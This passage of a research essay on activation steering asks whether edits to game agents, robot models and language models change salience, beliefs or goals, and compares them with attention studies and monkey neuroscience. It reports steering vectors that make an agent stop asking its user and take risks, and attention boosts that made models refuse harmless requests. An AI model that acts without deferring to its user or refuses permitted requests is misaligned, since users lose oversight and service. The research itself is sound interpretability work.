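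Other methods use altered pictures to deal with distractors. *TAG* (2026) compares a model's predictions for a picture containing the target with those for a counterfactual picture, and uses the difference to reduce grasps of the wrong object. This difference is similar in form to the cheese vector. *Overcoming Visual Clutter in Vision Language Action Models via Concept-Gated Visual Distillation* (2026) describes a simpler method that erases distractors from the picture before the model receives it. This edit changes only the model's visual input, so it could serve as a comparison for activation edits, as mazes without cheese did for the cheese vector.

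A test of steering should include a scene without the named object. *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (2025) uses such scenes to test unedited models, and counts a trial as a success only if the arm picks up nothing. If the arm still reaches for a particular place after an edit, the edit may have added a fixed pull toward that place or made the model represent the object as being there. If the arm grasps whatever is available, the edit may have made the model less selective about objects.

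### The combinations still missing

The experiments on game-playing agents cover different parts of the predicted pattern.

| Edit | Nothing there | Object the agent seeks | Neutral object | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raising channel 55 in the maze | Attracts | No result | No result | None in the game |
| Setting arms to zero in Heist | No result | Repels | No result | None in the game |
| Buzzsaw edit in CoinRun | Not applicable | No separate result | No result | Less avoidance of buzzsaws only |

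The maze result fits both an additive pull and a false belief in cheese, and the Heist result fits a negative pull, a gain of zero or a belief that nothing is left to collect. The CoinRun result fits either blindness or indifference to buzzsaws. No row combines an edit at a chosen place with both good and bad objects there, the comparison that best separates a pull from a gain. This comparison may be easiest in Heist, because the place edit already works there. A researcher could train a new agent on a version with a hazard, find the channels that mark regions, and set them to zero in arms containing a key, a hazard or nothing.

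## Tests that change the task

The maze agent can't be tested by changing its task. Cheese always earned a reward in training, and the agent's only input is a picture of the maze, so a researcher can't indicate that cheese is now worthless. Retraining the agent to avoid cheese would produce a different network.

A suitable agent would need a signal indicating its current task. A researcher could train a new mouse to seek cheese when the maze walls are green, ignore it when they are grey, and avoid it when they are red. Wall colour would be a better signal than a coloured border, which might not affect cells near the middle of the edited layer.

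The researcher would then apply the same edit under each colour. As in the toy model, the effect of a false belief about cheese, or of a higher gain at a square with cheese, should vanish under grey and reverse under red. An additive pull or a new goal of finding keys should have the same effect under all three colours.

Even without an edit, the colours would help separate activations that represent the cheese's location from those that represent how attractive its square is. Under red walls, the location activations should stay the same, while the attractiveness activations should fall or change sign.

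### Changing the next move after an edit

The clearest experiment of this kind is in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026). They trained language models with seven billion parameters on a puzzle in which the right continuation is always known. The model reads a starting state and a list of moves, then writes the state after each move. A state has a visible part with four possible values and a hidden bit that is 0 or 1. The order of the moves affects the hidden bit but not the visible part.

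The puzzle has two versions, Q8 and D8, named after two mathematical groups with eight elements. They differ only in how moves change the hidden bit. For example, making a certain move twice restores the visible part in both versions, but it flips the hidden bit in Q8 and restores it in D8.

For example, when the model had just written a hidden bit of 1, the researchers left the written 1 in place but changed the activations behind it to resemble those for a 0. They averaged the activations for each value of the bit and added the difference between the averages, restricting the edit to 16 directions in the 3,584-dimensional activation space (a rank-16 edit). If the later layers use these activations as the current state, the model should apply the next move as if the bit were 0.

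The next hidden bit agreed with the edited state 80% of the time in Q8 and 91% of the time in D8, compared with about 2% for edits of the same rank in random directions.

An edit that pushed the model towards a particular answer might also score well here. The researchers therefore kept the edited state but swapped the next move for one that leads to a different hidden bit. If the edit had fixed the answer, the swap would have made no difference. Instead, the model gave the answer for the actual move more often than the answer for the other move, by 57 percentage points in Q8 and 68 in D8.

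Another control used activations copied from a real run in which the edited state had come before a different answer. In Q8, the model followed the current move in 80% of cases and gave the other run's answer in 20%. The results were at least as strong in a second model, Mistral-7B, where agreement with the edited state reached 93% and 94%.

These controls do not rule out that the edit simply reverses the model's usual answer. In both versions of the puzzle, flipping the current hidden bit always flips the next one, whatever the move, so such an edit would pass all of these tests. This explanation seems less likely, because the edit acts on the current state before the model works out the next one. A puzzle with a move that resets the hidden bit to 0 could settle the question. Editing the state before a reset should leave the model's answer unchanged, but an edit that reverses answers would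 make it wrong.

Shih and colleagues propose, as a general criterion, that an edit counts as changing a state only if later computation uses the edited value as that state. For the mouse, a belief edit would meet this criterion if its effect reversed when the walls were red.

### Getting the same answer in another way

The same study applied this standard to function vectors, a common way of steering language models. A model given "dog → perro, cat → gato" will translate the next word into Spanish. To make a function vector for such a task, researchers find the attention heads (the parts of the network that move information between words) that contribute most to it and average their outputs over many prompts. When they add the result to the activations on a new prompt, the model tends to do the task even without useful examples. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) concluded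 that these vectors act as references to functions, partly because boosting the same output words directly did not reproduce their full effect.

Shih and colleagues asked whether a function vector puts the model into the state it is normally in when it does the task. They gave the model prompts with shuffled examples, such as "dog → gato", and compared its activations with those for the correct examples. If the vector recreates the normal state at the edited layer, copying in the activation from the correct prompt at that layer should also work. The vector should also still work when scaled down to the size of the natural difference between the two prompts' activations.

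The table shows how much each edit favoured the right answer, as a percentage of the effect of copying in the correct prompt's activations at the edited layer and all later layers.

| Edit | Qwen, present to past tense | Llama, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Activation from the correct prompt, one layer | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Function vector, natural size | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Function vector, usual size | 54.4% | 82.4% |

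At their usual size, the vectors were 77 times as large as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as large in Llama. Both ratios are well above the ninefold increase in channel 55, although a single cell and a whole vector aren't strictly comparable.

The models may still have a normal task state somewhere else, perhaps at earlier words in the prompt or spread over several layers. Copying one activation would then miss it. The researchers also chose one task and one layer per model because steering worked well there. But a vector that works only at many times the natural size probably isn't restoring the model's normal activation at that layer.

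Two edits can lead to similar answers without changing the same activations. On the Q8 puzzle, a function vector produced the intended next state 64.3% of the time, not far below the 80% for the direct edit to the hidden bit. Yet at most 13.4% of the vector's squared length lay in the 16 directions of that edit, so the two edits changed mostly different activations.

In another test, the researchers kept the task the same but changed which output label stood for which answer. The unedited models adapted to the new labels. The vector's effect did not reverse with the labels, and part of it stayed tied to the same word. This resembles an additive pull, but towards a word instead of a location.

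### Edits that do more than their names suggest

A vector is named for how researchers made it, but its effects may be much broader. Shih and colleagues compared each function vector with other directions of the same size. Llama responded only to the function vector for the task. Qwen responded more strongly to three other directions (61% to 67%) than to the function vector (54%). Two of these directions came from differences between correct and shuffled prompts for the same task, and the third was the function vector for another task. A random direction had an effect of only 17.5%, so Qwen wasn't responding to just any disturbance of that size.

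*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (Yap, 2026) found a similar overlap between character traits. Yap made vectors for five traits of a language model that can search the web, run code, use files or ask the user for help, and tested them in 50 scenarios. The table gives each vector's effect on four measures, in standard deviations.

| Vector | Not asking the user | Using tools | Persistence | Risk-taking |
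|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.94 |
| Tool use | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| Persistence | 1.29 | 0.25 | −0.52 | 0.47 |
| Risk-taking | 1.29 | 0.26 | −0.49 | 0.40 |
| Deference | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.65 |

No vector had its largest effect on its own trait alone. The persistence vector made the model less persistent, and the deference vector made it ask the user less often. Yap concludes that all five vectors mainly change the model's disposition to act independently instead of deferring to the user.

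The vectors for tool use and risk-taking act at the same layer and are almost perpendicular, yet both stopped the model from asking. Showing that two edits point in different directions therefore doesn't establish that they do different things.

Part of the overlap may come from the measures, because a run counts as "not asking" even if the model does nothing. With the risk-taking vector, the model used no tools in 70% of scenarios, compared with 38% without an edit, so some of its apparent independence may be a failure to act. The vectors that did make the model more active also had somewhat different effects. With the autonomy vector, 48% of tool calls ran code, while with a stronger dose of the tool-use vector, 88% were web searches.

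If adding the tool-use vector makes the model search the web more, the model may have come to value searching, or it may just have become less inclined to ask for help and turned to searching as the next easiest option. Removing the search tool, or telling the model that each search costs money, would help distinguish these explanations.

### Taking a vector to a new prompt

A steering vector has to keep working under small changes before anyone can test it on a new task. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) summarises a 2024 study by Tan and colleagues, who found that steering vectors often carried over poorly even to slightly reworded prompts. They also found that, on prompts like those used to make the vector, it had a strong effect in some cases and no effect or the opposite effect in others.

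*Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) suggests one reason. The researchers made function vectors for seven relations, such as opposites and synonyms, from three kinds of prompt: open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions. For the same relation, vectors from open questions were almost perpendicular to those from multiple-choice questions, so the vectors contained a lot of information about the format as well as the relation.

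In one example, the researchers steered Llama towards the opposite of "salty". A function vector made from open English questions raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. A vector made from French questions mostly raised the probability of French words, and one made from multiple-choice questions raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points, apparently because the answers in those questions began with one.

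The researchers also made what they call concept vectors from attention heads whose outputs were similar for the same relation in every format, instead of from the heads with the most effect on the answer. The two methods chose almost entirely different heads. Concept vectors had smaller effects when the format stayed the same, but they transferred better to other formats. In the example, they raised the probability of "sweet" by 49, 54 and 35 points, depending on the format they came from.

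A failure to carry over therefore doesn't show that an edit worked on salience. A function vector could represent a relation and still fail because it also makes the model output a bracket. Success across formats is more informative, but the task hasn't changed, because the model still has to do the same thing with the relation. To change the task, a researcher could keep the edit for opposites and ask the model to name any word except the opposite. "Sweet" should become less likely if the edit changed which relation the model represents, but more likely, even though it is now wrong, if the edit only made the word more prominent.

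### Robots and game agents on other tasks

Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, tested edits to robot models on tasks the edits weren't built for. The researchers recorded a model's activations while it succeeded and failed at one task, and found patterns that were prominent only in the successes. At each step, the edit preserves these patterns and weakens the rest. They report that many edits still raised the success rate on other tasks, sometimes by more than an edit made for that task.

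The size of these gains is uncertain. The study reports that the best edit from another task raised success at moving cheese and butter by 80 percentage points. But its main results put success on this task at 60% without steering, so the gain could be at most 40 points. The table of transfers also lists only the two best source tasks for each target, which favours lucky results, and even some of these made the robot perform worse.

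More usefully, the researchers compared all pairs of tasks. Edits carried over better between tasks whose failures looked alike inside the network, with correlations of 0.30 and 0.49 on two sets of tasks. Similarity between the successes made no clear difference. The edits may therefore prevent common mistakes, which would help with many tasks without changing the robot's goal. Success rates alone can't show whether this is the case, so the researchers would also need to record which object or place the gripper went to, especially in failed attempts.

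Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, did look at where the robot went. They recorded π0.5's activations during one task, then copied them into the model when it was given a different scene and instruction. The robot reproduced the first task's movements in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. The figures for two other models, SmolVLA and GR00T N1.5, were 52.1% and 57.0%. On a real arm, the researchers also moved the original object by 10 to 15 centimetres. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the object's old position and tried to grasp there, even if the spot was empty or held the wrong block.

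The edit kept its effect when the task, the object and the scene changed, as an additive pull would. But it replaced the activations for all 50 of the arm's planned movements, at two layers and at every step. The new instruction had little chance to affect what came after the edit, so the result doesn't show that a new instruction would have no effect on π0.5 after a smaller edit. A change of task is a fair test only if information about the new task can still reach the later layers. An edit to one channel of the mouse's network would meet this condition, because it leaves the other 127 channels unchanged.

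Other researchers have steered agents in simple grids without changing the task. In *Policy Gradient Steering*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026) trained an agent to reach a goal by either of two routes. Their edit raised the probability of taking the upper route from 43% to 82% and hardly lengthened the agent's path, but they didn't move the goal to a place where the upper route would be a detour. An agent that valued the upper route might take the detour, while one that had only become more likely to step up at the fork might get lost.

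They also made edits for three chess tactics, which involve attacking two pieces or exploiting one piece standing in front of another. Each edit made the right move more likely in puzzles about its own tactic, and the average improvement was about twice as large with all three active. The researchers take this as evidence that the edits are compatible. It also suggests that an edit for one tactic helps with the others, much as Yap's vectors for different traits had similar effects. Testing each edit alone on all three kinds of puzzle would show how much they overlap.

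Some edits are too weak for any transfer test. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a language model that walks through a grid with a key, a locked door and a goal. They edited activations from which they could predict how firmly the model had decided on a move. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move 3.6% of the time, the same as a random direction. Replacing all the activations over 12 words or word fragments with those from another run produced that run's move 20.8% of the time. Changing the task after the first edit would reveal nothing, because that edit had no measurable effect on the original task.

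### Goals that intrude on other tasks

One objection to all these tests is that a strong goal can also persist when the task changes. A hungry person sent to buy stamps may stop at a bakery. Similarly, an edited language model may keep returning to a subject because the edit changed either salience or a goal. Anthropic's Golden Gate Claude, for example, brought up the Golden Gate Bridge in unrelated conversations after researchers fixed its internal feature for the bridge at a high value. If an edit's effect survives a change of task, we therefore can't conclude that the edit changed salience.

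Objects can also distract a model from its task without any edit. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) told a language model to walk to a goal in a grid that contained a key but no door, so the key was useless. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. When one of two equally short routes had a key on it, the model collected the key 67.3% of the time. The key may have stood out, or the model may have had a lasting tendency to collect keys. The results fit both explanations because collecting the key hindered the task little or not at all.

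A better test penalises reaching the target. In the example of the mouse with coloured walls, the walls are now red, so reaching cheese loses points. The researcher edits an empty square and places real cheese on an unedited one. The table gives the scores in the toy model, where penalised cheese is worth −2. The goal edit in the last row makes cheese worth +2 whatever the wall colour.

| Edit | Edited empty square | Real cheese elsewhere | Chance of choosing the empty square |
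|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −2 | 88% |
| Additive salience | +1.5 | −2 | 97% |
| Gain | 0 | −2 | 88% |
| Belief | −2 | −2 | 50% |
| Goal (cheese) | 0 | +2 | 12% |

Both the additive pull and the goal now override the task, but the pull takes the mouse to the empty square, while the goal takes it to the cheese despite the penalty. A false belief makes the mouse avoid the empty square as much as it avoids the real cheese. The gain edit has no effect because there is nothing at the edited square to amplify. To test for it, the researcher would have to put penalised cheese there too and check whether the mouse avoids it more strongly.

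As before, the researcher should check that the unedited mouse avoids cheese under red walls. The researcher should also recolour the cheese in some trials, to rule out an edit that only made yellow more attractive.

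## Networks in which salience is edited by design

We don't know independently what an edit to channel 55 changes, so we can't use the maze agent to check the tests. But some researchers have designed edits specifically to change salience. If a test doesn't classify these as salience edits, the test is probably at fault.

### Boosting features in an image classifier

Lindsay and Miller (2018), in *How biological attention mechanisms improve task performance*, imitated visual attention in the image classifier VGG16. They replaced its last layer with 20 yes-or-no detectors for categories such as toasters and bathtubs, and trained these on ordinary photographs. They tested the detectors on harder pictures, made of two photographs overlaid or four in a grid. Each detector's category appeared in half of its test pictures, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Without attention, the detectors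 were right 64.4% of the time on overlaid pictures and 55.6% on grids.

To direct attention to a category, Lindsay and Miller multiplied the activity in each channel of a layer:

x = (1 + β × f) × max(I, 0)

Here, I is the input to a cell, x is its output, and β sets the strength of attention. The tuning value f measures how much more strongly, in standard deviations, the channel responds to the category than to the average picture. Attention to toasters therefore raises activity in channels that respond more to toasters than to the average picture and lowers it in the others. With β at 0.75 and f at a typical 0.38 or −0.38, activity rises or falls by 28.5%.

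Every cell of a channel gets the same multiplier, so this edit favours a feature wherever it appears. To direct attention to a quarter of the picture instead, Lindsay and Miller set f to +1 in that quarter and −1 elsewhere, in all channels. A β of 1 then doubles the activity in that quarter and reduces it to zero elsewhere.

Attention to a category helped more at later layers. At the last convolutional layer, it raised accuracy by 18.8 percentage points on overlaid pictures and 22.8 on grids. These gains use the best attention strength in each case, so a single fixed strength would do less well. In a simpler task, detecting stripes of a given orientation, the largest improvement was 14.4 points, at the tenth of 13 layers.

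Early layers gave weaker results partly because a channel's response to a category is a poor guide to its influence. Lindsay and Miller calculated how each channel's activity would have to change to make the network more likely to report a category. This value correlated with the tuning value at only about 0.2 in early layers and 0.5 in late ones. Some channels that responded strongly to a category made the network less likely to report it. Boosting a channel that responds to the cheese could likewise have an unexpected effect.

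### When a boost becomes a false belief

A detector scores a hit when it reports a target that is there, and a false alarm when it reports one that isn't. When Lindsay and Miller applied moderate attention at the last convolutional layer, hits rose for most categories with only a few more false alarms. As they strengthened it further, false alarms rose substantially, until the detectors made more mistakes than without attention.

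Suppose a toaster channel has an activity of 4 for a toaster and 2 for a shiny kettle, and the detector reports a toaster when the activity is above 3. Multiplying the activity by 1.25 gives 5 and 2.5, so the detector still classifies both correctly. Multiplying it by 1.6 gives 6.4 and 3.2, so the detector now reports a toaster for the kettle too.

Two standard measures separate an improvement in telling pictures apart from a greater readiness to say yes:

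d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½ × (z(hits) + z(false alarms))

The function z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, with 50% at 0. The sensitivity d′ is higher when the detector separates the two kinds of picture better, and the criterion c is lower when it reports a target more readily. For example, 70% hits and 30% false alarms give a d′ of 1.05 and a c of 0. If a boost changes the rates to 90% and 60%, d′ is 1.03 and c is −0.77. The detector finds more targets but is no better at distinguishing them from other things, and its accuracy falls from 70% to 65%.

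In the task with stripes, both kinds of attention lowered the criterion and raised sensitivity. Attention to an orientation lowered the criterion more, while attention to a quarter of the picture raised sensitivity more. Editing the salience of a feature is therefore more likely to produce false reports than editing the salience of a location.

The gain g and the belief p are separate numbers in the toy model, but in a real network a gain applied early can become a false belief later, because the later layers' representations of what is in the picture are computed from earlier features. If a researcher boosted the mouse's response to yellow and the mouse then mistook a yellow key for cheese, the key would attract it only while cheese was worth something, so the task score would indicate a belief edit. That description would be correct for the later layers, even though the researcher had changed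 only the salience of yellow.

A moderate gain can raise hits before it raises false alarms, whereas planting the belief that a target is present should raise both. In a related test, Lindsay and Miller compared the gain with lowering the detector's threshold, which amounts to adding a constant at the last step. The gain produced more hits for the same rise in false alarms.

Gain also only multiplies activity that is already there, so its false alarms should mostly involve objects that resemble the target. A planted belief can work on an empty square, as the edit to channel 55 does. Multiplying channel 55 wouldn't have this effect, because its value at an empty square is slightly negative and would become more negative.

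The edit that directs attention to toasters can't have changed a preference for toasters, because the detectors have none. It could still be considered closer to a goal edit than to a salience edit, because the attention follows a target wherever the target is, and *The Costs and Benefits of Goal-Directed Attention in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* does describe this kind of edit as goal-directed. In an agent, a salience edit of this kind could be confused with a goal edit, as with the yellow keys in the toy model. Directing attention to a place avoids this problem.

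### Gain or shifted receptive fields

When an animal attends to a place, its neurons respond more strongly to what is there, and their receptive fields shrink and shift towards it. Fox, Birman and colleagues (2023), in *Gain, not concomitant changes in spatial receptive field properties, improves task performance*, asked which of these changes helps. Seven people judged whether a grid of four photographs contained an example of a given category. A cue sometimes showed which quarter could contain it. With the cue, they needed to see the grid for 38 milliseconds to reach an accuracy that took 155 milliseconds without it.

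The researchers gave the same task to CORnet-Z, a four-layer image network modelled on the visual system. Before the first layer, they multiplied the pixel values in the cued quarter of the image by up to four at the centre and by less towards the edges. This improved the network's performance about as much as the cue improved people's. It also shifted and resized receptive fields in later layers.

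They then built versions of the network that each had only one change. In one version, they rewired the connections between the picture and the first layer to shift receptive fields without gain. In another, they applied gain alone by multiplying the whole quarter by one number and processing each quarter separately. The table gives the median AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random picture with the target higher than a random picture without it.

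| Version of the network | Median AUC |
|---|---|
| No attention | 0.71 |
| Original gain, up to 4× | 0.80 |
| Shifted receptive fields only | 0.71 |
| Resized receptive fields only | 0.69 |
| Changed sensitivity within receptive fields only | 0.69 |
| Gain only | 0.78 |

Gain explained nearly all of the improvement. When the researchers left the pictures unchanged and multiplied the last layer by the average gain that had reached it, the AUC was 0.79. When they applied the original gain and divided it out at the last layer, the AUC fell back to 0.72.

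They also tried a detector that used only the cued quarter of the last layer. It did better than the ordinary detector even without the gain, and adding the gain didn't improve it. The gain therefore helped by making the cued photograph count for more than the other three. A fixed bias towards "yes" would not have raised the AUC, because it would have raised the scores of pictures with and without the target equally.

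The cue was always right, so this experiment doesn't show how the network would behave if the target were in another quarter. We expect gain would make the network miss more of those targets. A test with misleading cues would also show whether it starts to report them as being in the cued quarter.

### Turning up words in a language model

Language models offer a second case, because researchers can change how much each word influences the model without changing the word. When the model is about to write its next word, each attention head scores the words so far, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and combines the words' contents:

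output = Σ α(t) × v(t)

Here α(t) is the weight on word t, and v(t) is the content that the head takes from that word. The weight acts much like the gain in the toy model.

*Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) introduced PASTA, which lets a user mark some of the words in a prompt. In chosen attention heads, PASTA multiplies the weight of every unmarked word by 0.01 and rescales all the weights to add up to 1. Marked words that had 10% of a head's attention then get about 92%, whatever their meaning.

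The researchers chose the heads by steering each one separately on examples from several tasks and keeping those that ranked highly on every task. Steering only these heads worked better than steering all of them. They tested LLaMA-7B on four tasks, including giving an answer in a particular format. Its average score was 67% with ordinary prompts and 95% with PASTA. Putting asterisks around the same words instead of using PASTA lowered the average to 49%.

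Later methods make the change at other steps. Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, add a constant B to the marked words' scores before the head turns these into weights. This multiplies the marked words' weights by e^B relative to those of the other words, or by about 4.5 when B is 1.5. The same edit can therefore be additive in the scores and a gain in the weights.

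SpotLight (Venkateswaran and Contractor, 2025, *Spotlight Your Instructions*) adjusts this constant so that marked words get roughly 10% of the attention. If they have 2%, it multiplies their weight by 5 before rescaling, and if they already have 10%, it does nothing. SEKA (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026, *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*) changes the keys, the vectors from which heads calculate the scores. It strengthens the parts of a marked word's key that tend to indicate relevance to the question, so the boost depends partly on content.

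*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes V-Steer, a method for handling conflicts between a system instruction, which comes from whoever runs the application, and a user's instruction. In heads that favour the user's instruction, V-Steer multiplies the contents of the system instruction by 3.5 and those of the user's by 0.25, without changing the weights.

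| Method | Measure | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpotLight | Prompts with every instruction followed, average of seven models | 43% | 51% |
| SEKA | New fact preferred to old fact, Qwen3-8B | 39% | 99% |
| V-Steer | System instruction followed, Llama-3.1-8B | 7% | 84% |

### Marked words that are false, irrelevant or forbidding

In most of these experiments, the model ought to follow the marked words, so better results don't show what happens when it shouldn't. One of the PASTA tasks comes closer to showing this. A prompt states that the basketball player Kevin Garnett used to play basketball but is currently a baseball player, and the researchers mark the false part. LLaMA-7B preferred the false claims to the true ones in 58.5% of cases without steering and 99.6% with it. Marking therefore gave the words more influence even though they were untrue. But the prompt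 presents them as current, so the model was also right to use them.

Zeng and colleagues tested V-Steer on conflicting instructions from people with different authority, such as a CEO and an intern. When they boosted the less authoritative instruction and weakened the other, Llama-3.1-8B's compliance with the more authoritative one fell from 42.1% to 14.9%. The edit evidently works against the more authoritative instruction too. Part of the drop may come from weakening that instruction, and the figures don't measure how often the model obeyed the other one.

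Li and colleagues gave models a question and 30 passages, only one of which contained the answer. Models usually do worse when that passage is in the middle, so the researchers marked passages 5 to 25 to receive more attention. With SEKA, accuracy in the middle rose substantially. When the answer was in one of the first four or last five passages, all the marked passages were irrelevant, yet accuracy didn't fall much when the researchers steered 41 to 48 heads of Qwen3-8B. An irrelevant passage can apparently get more attention without determining the answer, although SEKA may also have boosted these passages less. PASTA, which ignores content, generally made the models less accurate than no steering, even when all the passages were marked, so irrelevant marked text can't be the whole reason.

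The closest parallel to the hazard test is an example from Venkateswaran and Contractor. The marked instructions told Qwen2.5 7B not to discuss investments, and the user asked about investments. Without steering, the model discussed Bitcoin and Ethereum, but when SpotLight boosted the instructions, it avoided the subject. The boost strengthened the prohibition, as gain strengthens the effect of a hazard. If the boost had only drawn the model towards whatever the marked words mention, the model should have talked about investments more. This is a single example, but a researcher could easily repeat it with many forbidden topics.

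Language models also produce something like false alarms. Venkateswaran and Contractor increased the share of attention that models gave to instructions to refuse harmful requests, then asked harmless questions with alarming wording, such as how to "blow up" on social media. As that share grew, the models refused more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. With the steering method PASTA, two models refused every harmless request. These models may have come to represent the requests as harmful, or the steering may just have made the words of a refusal more likely. Asking the steered model whether each request is harmful, without asking it to comply, would help distinguish these explanations.

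Guardieiro and colleagues predict that too much attention to the instruction can also leave too little for the user's question, because the attention weights add up to 1. *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts* (2025) describes a different problem with its method, which pushes attention heads towards relevant text. The best setting raised accuracy from 59.4% to 67.1%, but a stronger push also increased attention to irrelevant text, and accuracy fell below 59.4%.

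### Attraction regardless of content

These edits mostly apply the same multiplier regardless of what is at the marked place. A quarter of a picture gets the same gain whether it contains a toaster or a bathtub, and PASTA boosts a lie the same way it boosts an instruction. But the network's behaviour still depends on the content. The image network gets better at telling whether the target is in the cued quarter, and the language model avoids a subject when the instruction prohibiting it is boosted. *Tinted Frames* (2026) reports a similar effect in models that answer questions about pictures. Raising their total attention to the picture, without changing how that attention was distributed across it, made their answers more accurate.

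Amplifying the marked text should also change little when that text requires nothing new. Zeng and colleagues applied V-Steer to prompts in which the system and user instructions agreed. The average score fell only from 55.6% to 53.6%, although two safety measures fell by about 8 points each.

"Indiscriminate attraction", in which behaviour goes to the edited place whatever is there, is a poor general test for salience because it detects only additive salience. Most of the edits in this section were built to change salience, but their effects look more like gain, so the test would classify them as something other than salience. It can also mistake a false belief, or a goal of reaching a place, for additive salience.

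A researcher could use these methods to calibrate the tests on the mouse. At the layer with channel 55, they could multiply all 128 channels by 1 + β in the cells around a chosen square and by 1 − β elsewhere, as Lindsay and Miller did for a quarter of a picture. If there is cheese in two places and the chosen square is one of them, this edit should draw the mouse there. At an empty square it should have much less effect, though it would also amplify walls and open paths. The researcher could then run the same trials on channel 55 and compare the results with those of this edit, which is designed to change salience.

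## Salience and value in animal brains

Neuroscientists faced the same ambiguity years before anyone edited the mouse's network. In several areas of a monkey's brain, neurons fire faster when a picture signals a larger juice reward. The faster firing may reflect the picture's value, but the prospect of more juice also makes the monkey more attentive and keener to act, and either effect could speed up the neurons. Leathers (2015), in *Representation of Value and Salience in the Primate Brain*, recounts how Maunsell warned in 2004 that signals described as value might really be attention. Roesch and Olson even found that activity in some muscles, which don't evaluate options, rose with the size of the expected reward.

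### Adding penalties

The standard way to distinguish value from salience is to include pictures that signal a penalty. A larger penalty makes a picture worth less but more important to notice. Suppose a large reward is worth 2, a small reward 1, a small penalty −1 and a large penalty −2. A neuron that tracks value follows these numbers, while one that tracks salience follows 2, 1, 1, 2. With rewards alone, both neurons' responses rise from 1 to 2, so we can't tell them apart.

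This kind of salience depends on what a picture predicts, but not on whether the predicted outcome is good or bad. It therefore differs from the toy model's fixed pull and gain, which an edit can set at a location regardless of what is there.

Roesch and Olson used this design in 2004 on two areas of the monkey brain. Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, fired more for larger rewards and less for larger penalties, as a value signal should. Neurons in the premotor cortex, which helps to prepare movements, fired more for both larger rewards and larger penalties. Earlier experiments couldn't have separated value from motivation. For example, orbitofrontal neurons fire less for a food once the animal has eaten its fill, but *Impact of appetitive and aversive outcomes on brain responses* points out that the animal is then also less motivated to get it. *Separate Populations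 of Neurons in Ventral Striatum Encode Value and Motivation* reports both signals in a single region deeper in the brain.

### The intraparietal dispute

In 2012, Leathers and Olson applied the design to the lateral intraparietal area, a part of the cortex that helps direct attention and eye movements. Each neuron there responds mainly to one part of the visual field, its response field. Earlier studies had found that these neurons fire more when looking into the response field will earn a larger reward. Many researchers concluded that the neurons represent "action value", the worth of each possible eye movement, and that the monkey's choice results from competition among the neurons.

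Two pictures appeared for half a second, one on each side of a point the monkey was staring at. About a second later, the monkey chose one by looking at where it had been. The rewards were drops of water. As a penalty, the monkey had to keep staring at a small copy of the picture, for 8 seconds or 1 second in one monkey and for 3.2 or 0.4 seconds in the other. The monkeys nearly always chose the better outcome.

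The most informative trials paired a picture signaling a large penalty with one signaling a small penalty. The monkeys looked away from the large-penalty picture, but the neurons fired more when that picture was in their response field. Among trials with the same eye movement, the 67 neurons fired on average 31% more for a large penalty than for a small one, and 21% more for a large reward than for a small one. Carnegie Mellon University's *Look Here!* (2012) illustrates the finding with a 20-dollar bill and a snake on the pavement. Both catch a walker's eye, but other brain areas control which one the walker picks up.

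The pictures' appearance doesn't explain this, because the pictures that signaled a large penalty to one monkey signaled a small reward to the other. General alertness doesn't explain it either, because a picture outside the response field had only a weak and inconsistent effect.

Leathers later recorded 50 neurons in the amygdala, a deep brain structure involved in emotion, during the same task. These neurons fired more for larger rewards and less for larger penalties. The penalty result may not be robust, because the title of an earlier conference abstract on one of the monkeys describes the penalty signals as "weak and inconsistent".

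He also tried to remove salience while keeping value. One option was a distinctive picture that earned a small, certain reward. The other was one of two blended pictures that looked almost identical, although one earned a large reward and the other earned nothing. The monkeys could tell the blends apart and chose correctly about 75% of the time. In the first 250 milliseconds, the amygdala neurons fired significantly more for the rewarding blend, but the intraparietal neurons didn't.

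This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the penalties. The analysis used trials in which the monkey chose the blended picture, and a monkey that chose the worthless one had probably mistaken it for the other, so a neuron that tracked the value the monkey expected would fire equally for both. Leathers acknowledges this possibility.

Newsome, Glimcher and colleagues (2013) commented that the 2012 study's salience result was interesting but its conclusion was too strong. Several of them had done the research behind the action-value view. They objected that the recorded neurons showed unusually little activity related to the coming eye movement while the monkey waited to make it, and that neurons not involved in planning an eye movement can't be expected to signal its value.

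Leathers and Olson replied that they had tested a claim about the start of the trial, when the monkey makes its decision. Their neurons fired more for large rewards at that point, the same response that had inspired the action-value view. They said the later activity was weak because they hadn't centred the pictures on each neuron's response field and no targets stayed on the screen during the wait. Three neurons did show all the later signals the critics expected, and these also fired more for larger penalties.

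Three neurons is a very small sample, but the reply works for their early activity. If a neuron fires more as the penalty for looking somewhere grows, it can't be signalling the value of looking there. The same neurons could still signal value later in the trial. Other samples might give different results, because *Neuronal Response to Reward and Luminance in Macaque LIP During Saccadic Choice* describes growing evidence that parts of this area differ in function.

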